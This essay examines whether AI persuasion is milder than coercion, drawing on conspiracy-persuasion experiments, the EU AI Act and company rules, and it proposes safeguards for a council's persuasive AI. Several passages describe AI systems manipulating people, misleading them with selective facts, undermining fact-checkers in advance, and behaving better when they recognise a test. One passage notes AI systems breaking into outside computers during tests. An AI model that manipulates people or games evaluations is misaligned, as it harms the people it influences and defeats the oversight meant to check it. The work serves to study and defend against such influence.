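Experiments have settled the dispute at the lower end. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the evidence that AI can out-persuade human experts definitive, though he co-founded Anthropic, which made one of the systems. That evidence, from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, shows no sign of hypnosis. The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could say in the time available. This gives some support to the view that the communication channel limits what intelligence can do, but an AI can already beat a world champion using text.

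Whether persuasion ranks as less restrictive than coercion may not depend on extreme persuasive ability, because a slight advantage can be enough to impose a restriction. Suppose the council has eleven members, and five of them want to ban garden fires. An AI that wants the ban needs only one more vote. If each of the other six has an independent one-in-five chance of being persuaded, the AI has about a 74% chance of getting its majority. Most of the councillors it talks to will probably refuse, so its influence will look mild, but if even one agrees, the ban will apply to all 1,000 householders.

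### Does it help if the persuader is right?

Suppose the AI is right that the smoke is making the boy next door ill and that people ought to stop causing it. That is a strong reason to try to stop them, but it supports banning the smoke as much as talking to them about it. A good goal doesn't make the means less restrictive, just as a prison sentence restricts a guilty man as much as an innocent one.

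Whether the AI is right can still affect what a householder learns from the conversation. If she understands why the smoke is harmful, she will probably think twice about burning old paint tins as well. But if she stopped out of a vague dread of the AI's disapproval, she has learned nothing she can use elsewhere, even though the AI was right.

She also has to decide whether to believe it. The two imaginary AIs each got 990 of 1,000 people to stop when the fumes were dangerous, but when the fumes were harmless, the first got 80 people to stop and the second got 970. A householder who is at first 30% sure that the fumes are dangerous has odds of 3 to 7. If the first AI persuades her to stop, she should multiply those odds by 990/80, or about 12.4, which makes her 84% sure. If the second AI persuades her, she should multiply them by 990/970, or about 1.02, which leaves her about 30% sure.

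So the more skilfully an AI can argue for a false conclusion, the weaker its arguments are as evidence. A householder who knew these figures should almost entirely ignore the AI that scored 970, even when it happened to be right, but in practice nearly everyone gave in to it.

An honest AI has this problem too. If it could have argued just as convincingly for a falsehood, it can't show by argument alone that it hasn't. People who know such persuaders exist might reasonably stop changing their minds in response to any AI's arguments. They would be safer from bad arguments, but they would also miss good ones, such as one that could persuade them to stop exposing the boy next door to smoke.

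### Strong arguments and strong arguing

Scott Alexander, a blogger quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. He thinks violence and rhetoric have no such bias. He adds that debate has this advantage in ideal conditions, which may never occur. A strong argument is asymmetric in his sense because its force comes from the facts, whereas skilled arguing works whatever the facts are.

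One can tell them apart by asking whether the same persuader, using the same skill, would have convinced the same listener of the opposite conclusion. If so, the result depended on the persuader's aims, or on who gave it instructions, and hardly at all on the evidence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran an experiment close to this. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued either for or against it, and then rated their belief again. An automated check classed 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false. The table shows how many points the average participant moved toward the position the AI argued.

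| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These systems could persuade people of either conclusion, with no consistent advantage for the truth, except when the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate. In the first study, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and felt they had learned more from them. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, so their trust didn't help them judge which conclusion was true.

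The truth did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for one, that share rose by only about nine points, which could have been due to chance. This is a little encouraging for the farmers, since they have more to lose by acting on a belief than by holding it.

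When the AI was told to use only accurate claims, its arguments against a conspiracy worked about as well as before, but its arguments for one lost nearly two-thirds of their effect. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Accurate claims could still promote a conspiracy, with a remaining effect of 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues think the AI was still misleading people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

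Unlike the other recent systems, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory when Costello and colleagues told it to promote one, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The experiment doesn't show that listeners would have resisted if GPT-5.2 had tried to promote the theory. One could still count the result as a pass, because GPT-5.2 wouldn't have argued for the opposite conclusion, but listeners were safe from it only as long as it kept declining to do so.

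The test also needs a question with a clear answer. Two good barristers could each win over a jury in a close case without manipulating anyone, because there are strong arguments on both sides. Some households may have similarly strong reasons for and against garden fires, so an AI that could have persuaded them to keep burning doesn't necessarily control them. The test is more informative for the farms, where carrying on is clearly the better choice. An AI that can persuade the 960 ordinary households to stop but not the 40 farmers is relying on its reasons, whereas one that persuades the farmers just as easily is persuading them by some other means.

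Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the persuasion. In the first study, after the AI had argued for a conspiracy, another copy of the AI told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the AI argued for the conspiracy. So people who couldn't spot a bad argument on their own could still reject it once they heard what was wrong with it. To be corrected in the same way, a householder would need someone who knew that the AI had misled her, and she would have to believe that person over an AI she had come to trust.

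## How do human rights law and AI rules rank manipulation?

A regulator could tell the householder that an AI has misled her, and the law could forbid anyone to mislead her that way in the first place. Human rights treaties already protect people's thoughts more strongly than their conduct. The European Union bans some manipulative AI, and AI companies have written their own rules. A council can still ban garden fires. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that lawmakers consider manipulation worse than an open ban.

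### Thoughts and conduct

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states limit how people act on their beliefs if the limits have a basis in law and are necessary to protect safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. It allows no limits on having a thought, and Article 4 doesn't let states suspend Article 18 even in an emergency. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, concludes that states can never lawfully interfere with this freedom.

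Suppose some of the 1,000 households light a bonfire every autumn for a religious festival, and throw plastic on it. A ban would limit how they practise their religion, so the council would have to show it was necessary, and a court might ask whether a milder measure would protect the neighbours equally well. Now suppose the council interferes with their thoughts in a way that Article 18 forbids. It can't argue that this spared everyone a fine or was the least restrictive means of clearing the air, because that defence is only available for rights that a state may limit.

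But Article 18 separates thought from conduct rather than manipulation from coercion. Its second paragraph forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a belief. If the council fined people £200 for believing that plastic fumes are harmless, it would violate the treaty as clearly as if it brainwashed them.

The closest thing to a precedent also involves open pressure. Shaheed found only one possible case in which the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the treaty, had ruled on freedom of thought. In *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), a South Korean prisoner spent years in solitary confinement under an "ideology conversion system". The system offered better treatment and a better chance of parole to inmates who renounced communism. The Committee found a violation.

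### Which influences violate freedom of thought?

Besides coercion, Shaheed describes two ways of altering thoughts that scholars think may violate the right. One is modification, which means directly changing someone's brain chemistry or function without their free and informed consent. Putting a drug in the tap water would be an example. On this view, both the open and the secret versions of Crutchfield's drug programme could be unlawful.

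The other is manipulation, where the boundary is much less clear. People influence one another's thoughts all the time, and Shaheed says that government nudges on nutrition or organ donation may not often raise human rights concerns. The treaty's drafters reasoned that "coercion" shouldn't cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". For the cases in between, he suggests that a court could consider several factors:

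- whether the person freely consented to the influence, knowing what it was
- whether a reasonable person would have been aware of it
- whether the influencer had much more power than she did, and used it to promote one view and exclude others
- whether the influence harmed her, or the influencer meant it to.

An AI that openly argues against garden fires would do well on the second factor and probably on the fourth. It might do badly on the third if most households consult no other source. Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary, and some consider it only an aggravating factor. Shaheed adds that influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought "even if the desired result is a commonly held good". If so, the council couldn't excuse manipulation by citing cleaner air.

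Courts have adopted little of this. International law doesn't define "thought", and Shaheed reports that the European Court of Human Rights avoids ruling on freedom of thought. The American Convention on Human Rights combines thought and expression in a single right, which is apparently not absolute. In one of the few relevant judgments, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to voters, threatened "ideological freedom".

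Freedom of thought is protected absolutely, so no benefit could justify a persuasive advertisement that violated it. This gives judges a strong reason to define violations narrowly. They may also weigh the influencer's purpose and power when deciding whether a violation has occurred, although neither can justify a violation once they have found one. The right is therefore less rigid in practice than its absolute protection suggests.

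### A right to mental integrity

Some scholars would rather rely on a right to mental integrity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it alongside physical integrity, and Shaheed finds similar protection in the American Convention and in the constitutions of Serbia and Switzerland. Some interpret the right as protecting people from significant interference with their minds without consent, including manipulation, but the courts had not elaborated on this when Shaheed wrote.

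The philosophers Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg describe one argument for such a right. The law forbids a surgeon to operate on a competent adult without her consent, even for her own good. On this argument, consistency requires the law to give her mind similar protection.

Telling someone an unwelcome truth can change their mind significantly without their consent. A woman who learns from a friend that her husband is having an affair may never think about her marriage the same way again, but the friend hasn't violated her rights. The right would therefore have to depend on how someone changes a mind, as well as how much. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs, from indirect ones that work through what a person sees and hears. Their distinction protects the friend, but it would also permit a highly manipulative AI unless the law added further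 tests.

A right to mental integrity might also be easier to limit than freedom of thought. The EU Charter generally permits proportionate limits on the rights it contains. If that rule applied to mental integrity, a court could ask whether a manipulative conversation restricted people less than a ban.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 5(1)(a) bans companies and public bodies from supplying or using an AI system if it uses certain techniques, distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission explains these conditions in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

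The ban applies only to techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones as presenting false or misleading information. A technique can qualify even if no human intended it, because an AI can learn such techniques from its training data. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it is wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the influence to be hidden.

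The technique must then have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't have. Changing 950 minds doesn't meet this condition by itself. However, the Commission draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group that the AI targets, but they can consider a particular person if the AI has tailored its approach to her. This improves on Saghai's test of resistibility, which considered only the average person.

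Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Here is how the ban might apply if the council were in the EU:

| What the AI does | Forbidden technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
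|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the fumes accurately, and a household stops burning plastic | No | No | No | No |
| Explains the fumes accurately, and a farmer spends his savings on private waste collection | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hides images in a video, and a household stops burning plastic | Yes | Yes, if the images work | No | No |
| Invents a study, and a farmer spends his savings on private waste collection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

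The third row follows an example in the European Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water would be banned, even if its maker only wanted them to be healthy.

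The Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy and dignity. The smoking chatbot also interferes with autonomy, but the ban doesn't cover it because it benefits people. The guidelines therefore conflict with Shaheed's view that a good result doesn't excuse an influence that undermines someone's reasoning. Other EU laws might still forbid the chatbot, since consumer law, for example, doesn't require significant harm.

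The ban does not cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives and how it works, and it gives people accurate, relevant information and helps them evaluate it. Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable, as when students knowingly choose an AI that uses one to teach them a language faster.

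The Commission adds that persuasion benefits both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction fits a salesman better than a council asking a householder to give up garden fires. The boy next door gets most of the benefit, but an honest appeal on his behalf isn't manipulation just because the householder gains little.

### Enforcement so far

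Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, noted that there was little practical experience with the bans. Most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of banned practices. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

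The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Chatbots must also now tell people that they are talking to an AI. That would help a householder who mistook the AI for a neighbour, but she still wouldn't know what the AI was trying to get her to do.

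The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. They covered safety, security, transparency and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relying on anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations might follow in December or January, though the Commission said it had only asked for information.

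None of these was a case under Article 5(1)(a). The safety requests may have touched on manipulation, because makers of the most advanced models must also address it as a large-scale risk. But no regulator has yet shown in a published decision how to distinguish persuasion from unlawful manipulation.

### What the AI companies' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

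That warning sign would apply to an AI that brings up asthma because it has secretly found a boy's prescriptions, but not to an open guilt trip, which the rule about weaknesses might cover. These rules are strict, but they aren't among the constitution's "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do whatever the reason. The constitution lists both coercion and deception among illegitimate ways of gaining power, without ranking them.

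OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models' behavior, said in its 2025 editions that a model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. An AI that the council sends to people's doors serves the council's agenda, so this rule may not cover it. A separate passage rules out using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which fits this case better.

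Two other documents treat manipulation as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Manipulating 1,000 people about their rubbish would be very unlikely to meet that threshold.

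OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion in a similar way. At the "critical" level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. An AI that gets the 40 farmers to stop burning plastic when their alternatives are worse fits that description well. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks and said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

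This doesn't show that OpenAI thought persuasion was harmless. But the framework is meant to trigger safeguards before a model is released, whereas misuse investigations usually begin after someone has been influenced.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes manipulation as a form of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He thinks people have a moral right against it and wants the law to protect part of that right. He would start with the worst cases, in which companies trick people into giving up money or time they didn't really agree to give. For example, a website might hide the cost of a subscription.

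His caution is sensible. In an earlier paper, *Manipulation as Theft*, he warned that a general legal right could be vague and cover too much. People have long disagreed about how to define manipulation, which supports his warning. Starting with theft-like cases avoids most of that dispute, but it leaves out cases where an AI manipulates a householder for her neighbour's sake and takes nothing from her.

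The same paper gives two arguments for the moral right. A Kantian can say that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. Someone who cares mainly about welfare can say that it replaces the choices of people who know their own situation with the choices of outsiders who don't. The second argument fits the 40 farmers well.

Sunstein also applies both arguments to lies and paternalistic coercion. The argument about outsiders, for example, applies equally to a council that fines the farmers for their own good. So even an advocate of a right against manipulation needn't think manipulation is worse than an open ban.

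### Do these rules show that manipulation is worse?

One could argue that human rights law doesn't treat manipulation as milder than imprisonment. The law lets a state imprison people for what they do, sometimes for life, but never lets it forcibly change what they think. The people who drafted the main human rights treaties had seen governments do both. If manipulation were usually milder than imprisonment, it would seem odd that they didn't allow it as a humane alternative.

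Distrust can explain this equally well. A judge may not hear her brother's case, even if she would be fair, because outsiders couldn't easily tell and too many judges would abuse an exception. A government that could manipulate people for good purposes would similarly decide for itself which purposes were good, and the people it had manipulated might never object. An absolute rule therefore makes sense even if many of the acts it forbids would be milder than a fine.

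Companies also have reasons for their rules that are unrelated to this ranking. A chatbot company worries about manipulation because its product can manipulate people. It doesn't need to decide whether manipulating a farmer is worse than fining him, since the chatbot can't fine anyone. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has a similarly limited purpose. It covers AI and leaves a human canvasser who uses the same tricks to other laws.

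Between private individuals, however, the law generally punishes coercion more severely than manipulation. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to stop lighting fires. He commits a serious crime if he locks her in her house until she agrees, but usually no crime if he makes her feel guilty about his son's cough, even if he exaggerates the cough.

The law lets a council coerce people because the council has published its rule, elected members have voted for it, and anyone who breaks it can have their case heard in court, not because coercion is mild. Hidden influence can't easily go through the same procedure, because publishing the details may stop it from working. This is a good reason to let councils fine people but not manipulate them, though it concerns what officials can legitimately do rather than how much each measure restricts people.

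The rules are therefore weak evidence about morality, although a council still has to obey them. If hidden influence is unlawful and open persuasion fails, the council may have to choose a ban, even if hidden influence would have restricted people less. Similarly, a judge who recuses herself from her brother's case may have to leave it to someone less competent.

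## What would keep a far more capable persuader within the milder means?

A council that never influences people secretly must still decide what an AI may do openly. Suppose the AI could get nearly all of the 1,000 households to stop burning plastic, including most of the 40 remote farms. The council could announce the conversations, make them easy to leave, offer residents a second adviser, or ask for their consent beforehand. People devised most of these protections for persuaders about as clever as their listeners, so we should ask how well each would work against a much cleverer one.

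### Announcing the influence

Thaler and Sunstein use a version of the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its citizens. The council could easily defend a leaflet about fumes but would struggle to defend a plan to tell lonely people that their neighbours despise them. Anyone can apply the test by drafting the announcement and imagining how a public meeting would respond.

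Requiring persuaders to announce their methods would not rule out every bad one. Bovens distinguishes announcing that a type of nudge is in use from making each instance of it detectable. If the council declared in its newsletter that it was hiding images in its videos, everyone would know about the practice, but nobody could spot the image in a particular video. Thaler and Sunstein object to such influence because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor", as quoted in Pelle Hansen's blog post *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, agree that satisfying Rawls's principle isn't enough to make a nudge acceptable. In his later post, Hansen calls a nudge transparent if the people it affects can work out from the intervention itself who arranged it, what they intend, and how they are pursuing it.

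A very capable persuader could easily pass on the first two and fail on the third. A householder may know that the council sent the AI to get her to stop lighting fires, but not know why it asked about her mother before it mentioned the smoke. Bovens asks only that a watchful person could in principle unmask the influence, but the better the AI is at predicting her, the more watchful she would have to be. Outsiders could read the transcripts for her, but the methods Shen and colleagues tried for detecting influence in them hardly tracked how much people had been swayed.

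### Does a warning weaken a nudge?

Bovens also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, a warning would protect people by making the nudge less effective.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* with a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form came with answers already ticked, favouring comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others. The researchers told participants about the ticked answers either before they filled in the form or afterwards, and then let them revise it. The defaults still influenced their choices. According to slides that Hagmann (2014), one of the researchers, presented under the same title, the warning explained that other people had received the opposite default. Participants who read it therefore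 had no reason to treat the ticked answers as a doctor's advice.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the experiments that followed and finds much the same pattern. In one, researchers nudged people to give away €8 of a €10 fee, and telling them about the nudge made no clear difference. Only one study of defaults with real stakes found that disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, the share of participants who donated some of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%.

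Disclosure can even strengthen a nudge. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that people complied more with digital defaults when the designer volunteered information about them. *Nudgeability*, a review of when nudges work, suggests that people may treat a default as an expert's recommendation. It cites experiments in which a default choice of university courses had more effect when the researchers named the university administration as its source.

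*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Two corrections for publication bias removed this difference, although a third increased it. The difference also disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies with a control group that wasn't nudged. The safer conclusion is that disclosure doesn't clearly weaken nudges, or at least defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 effects. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

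Many participants may not have understood the warnings. In several studies that Michaelsen reviews, only about half could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. People can also spot a nudge without a warning, as 71% of students did in one experiment. So the groups with and without a warning may have differed less in what they knew than the researchers intended. Michaelsen adds that a warning can act as a second nudge. Paid online participants depend on the researcher's approval, and some warnings made it obvious what the researcher wanted them to do.

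The council would therefore probably lose little by being open, so it can't excuse secrecy by saying that openness would ruin the scheme. But residents wouldn't gain much power to resist either. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, question the usual link between openness and the power to resist. A diner who dislikes fruit can walk past it without noticing that the manager moved it to eye level. Conversely, the experiments suggest that people go along with a nudge that someone has just pointed out to them.

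### Labels, prompts and records

Labelling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to weaken them much either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

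The messages moved people by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label reduced the effect by only about one point compared with the human label, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Compared with no label, the difference was about a tenth of a point. Older participants reacted about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The messages came from GPT-4o in 2024 and relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues caution that a label might matter more for a message that imitates a personal story.

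Other studies seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive if a label attributed them to an AI. But those ratings don't measure whether the arguments persuaded anyone, since a listener can think less of a speaker and still end up agreeing.

A label shows that the speaker is an AI, but not what instructions it was given. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes that AI-written content should also carry a record of the exact model used, the prompt, and the model's full unedited output. Readers could look these up with a code attached to the message. For the council's AI, the record would show whether officials had asked it to explain the fumes or to get as many people as possible to stop. The council could easily meet this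 requirement because it commissioned the conversations. Enforcing it against everyone would be harder, because a hidden mark is difficult to embed in a short text, and companies can't record what a model writes when people download it and run it themselves.

A prompt also shows only what somebody asked the AI to do. If the AI picked up the aim of winning agreement from its training, reading the prompt won't reveal that.

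### What people would choose with time and information

Tarsney also offers a standard for the influence itself, calling a statement manipulative if it tends to move the listener's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under those conditions, she has received all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. She then judges what would suit her in her actual circumstances.

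Tarsney's standard avoids the question of whether an AI has intentions, covers true statements as well as lies, and leaves the values to the listener. Tarsney points out that if the standard were instead what is true or good for people, an AI could hide a vaccine's side effects to leave them with the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. His standard also protects the 40 farmers' choice. A farmer who has read everything about fumes and thought about where his plastic would otherwise go would still choose to burn it, so an AI that talks him out of it has manipulated him, even if everything it said was true.

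Tarsney deliberately judges manipulation by its outcome rather than its process, and he doesn't think it has to be hidden. So a subliminal image that gets someone to stop isn't manipulative on his account if that person would have endorsed stopping. The council would therefore also need the publicity requirement.

His standard has the great advantage of being testable. The council could divide 300 households at random into three groups of 100. It would leave the first group alone, send the AI to the second, and give the third a month to decide, a complete file of the research and independent experts to question. Suppose nobody in the first group stops, 95 households in the second stop, and 60 in the third decide that stopping is right for them. If the groups are alike, only about 60 of the households that talked to the AI would have endorsed stopping after proper reflection, so the AI must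 have got at least about 35 to do something they wouldn't have endorsed. The experiment doesn't identify which households those were, but the council could run it separately on farms.

Tarsney thinks such testing is unrealistic on a large scale because it would take thousands of hours of human work for each model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of one model. Testing a single AI with a single subject is more manageable, but a very capable AI might still recognise the trial and behave better during it.

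A persuader could also corrupt the comparison, because giving people information and time doesn't restore values the persuader has already changed. The third group should therefore be people who have never talked to the AI, and someone other than the AI should compile their file.

### Leaving and waiting

An easy exit, such as a button that ends the conversation, stops the AI from wearing people down. The council could check this by asking volunteers to leave after five minutes and counting how many do. But a skilled persuader can say something so interesting that nobody wants to leave, or ask a question that feels rude to ignore. A timer that ends every conversation after 15 minutes works better than a button, because the householder doesn't have to decide to use it and the AI can't talk her out of it.

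The number of visits matters as much as their length. Suppose each visit has an independent 10% chance of persuading a reluctant householder. Over a year, two visits would persuade about 19% of such people, and monthly visits about 72%. A rule that the AI may not return after a refusal would keep the figure at 10%.

Limits on speed and length can also reduce an AI to roughly human persuasiveness, as they did in the contest with the debaters. But they don't limit how well it chooses its words. An AI that could predict people's reactions might need only one short sentence to persuade them, even if it had to send it slowly.

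Delay gives people time to hear from others and to notice practical problems. The council could treat a person's agreement as final only if they confirm it a month later. The AI would have no contact with them during that month, since it could use reminders to continue its campaign. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, so the delay might filter out a good deal of agreement that people wouldn't stand by. The council could see how much by comparing the number who agree with the number who confirm.

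Delay has drawbacks too. If the smoke is making the boy next door ill, waiting a month means he breathes it for another month. Some people with good reasons to stop will also forget to confirm.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, suggest adding this sort of friction to chatbots more generally. They worry about influence that users contribute to and have stopped noticing because it is part of ordinary use. That worry applies more to a householder who has used the same assistant for years than to one who talks to the council's AI once. The long-time user may not think of the assistant's remarks about her bonfire as a conversation she could leave.

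### A second adviser

Tarsney proposes that other AI systems should check what a persuasive AI says and add the context it leaves out. If the council's AI cites three studies, a second system might mention the 40 it omitted. Developers could train such a system by rewarding comments that bring people closer to the conclusions others reached after long inquiry.

Tarsney thinks the second system would have a natural advantage, even against a somewhat more capable opponent. A persuader can lead someone towards what she would believe on reflection by giving her the information and letting her think. Misleading her means working against her own reasoning, and often keeping a set of falsehoods consistent. Tarsney observes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Plato couldn't persuade the people of Syracuse to adopt his political system.

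The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues make this advantage look smaller, because most of the AI systems misled people about as easily as they informed them. But no one else was there to rebut the AI during those conversations, and a later correction from another AI more than reversed the effect. These results support Tarsney's proposal more than his optimism about how well people do without help.

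The council could test the second adviser by having people insert known errors into the first AI's arguments and counting how many the adviser catches. It should also buy the two systems from different companies, since systems from the same company might miss the same errors. A much more capable persuader could still prepare its listeners to dismiss corrections, for example by casually mentioning beforehand that official fact-checkers always quibble. Tarsney suggests giving the defensive system full information about the persuader while hiding the defensive system's workings, or even its existence, from the persuader. He also admits that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice, in which case catching most of its attempts wouldn't be enough.

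Asking the persuader to check itself is an even weaker safeguard. Other researchers have suggested that users could ask a truthful AI whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney replies that a sufficiently capable AI could build enough trust to discourage users from asking, or give a misleading answer that wasn't false. Some people would also forget to ask.

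### Training people's own judgement

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with "boosts", which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A boost might teach drivers to ask "out of how many?" whenever they hear an alarming statistic. Drivers could then see through the claim that alcohol is responsible for 31% of traffic deaths, and ask the same question about claims from other officials or an AI.

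A boost should make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The council could test this by giving residents a sound argument and an unsound one, and checking whether the training widens the gap between how many accept the first and how many accept the second. A course that only makes people suspicious would reduce both numbers. A persuader who knows the course can avoid the tricks it covers, so boosts probably work best against methods that don't change much.

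Peter John and his colleagues developed a compromise called "nudge plus", in which the designer adds a moment of reflection to an ordinary nudge, during it or shortly before or after. In *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies*, John (2023) argues that this is usually more ethical than a nudge alone, because people can decide whether to go along with it. It is also easier to deliver on a large scale than citizens' juries and similar forums, which often had very small effects on people who had volunteered to attend.

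The council could ask the households it enrols in waste collection by default, "If you stop burning plastic, where will it go?" Most would write that the lorry takes it. A farmer would write that no lorry comes, and so find a reason to opt out before the default caused him any trouble.

John warns, though, that reflection can give people an "illusion of autonomy". A doctor might offer three treatments and insist that the choice is the patient's, while describing them so that only one sounds sensible. People may be less alert to this than to an ordinary nudge, because they have just been told they are free to choose. An AI could easily do the same by asking a householder to reflect on questions it has chosen. John also points out that reflection isn't always better, since a person who sees someone drowning may do more good by jumping in than by stopping to deliberate.

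### Consent, and who produced it

Strong influence can be mild if people have asked for it. A woman who keeps lighting fires out of habit might tell the AI to nag her every evening until she stops. She has chosen the method and the goal, and if she can cancel at any time, the nagging helps her carry out her own decision.

The other 999 households haven't asked for anything. The council could hold a vote on whether to send the AI, and John thinks democratic authorisation can come before or after a nudge. Afterwards seems much too late when the influence is strong, because if the AI has won over 950 people, their approval is also a result of its persuasion.

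Asking residents for consent beforehand helps only if the AI doesn't influence their answer. If it wrote the case for voting yes, residents would need to have consented to that campaign too, and an earlier vote counts as consent only if the AI didn't influence it either. The regress stops when the council gets back to a decision that the AI had no part in.

Whether people approve of a nudge also depends on how it is described to them. de Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues (2020), in *Simple nudges that are not so easy*, report that people tend to approve of a nudge when officials explain its purpose, such as helping them to eat healthily, and show more concern when the explanation stresses unconscious influence. Both descriptions can be true of the same nudge, so an AI that chose the description could probably get approval for many nudges.

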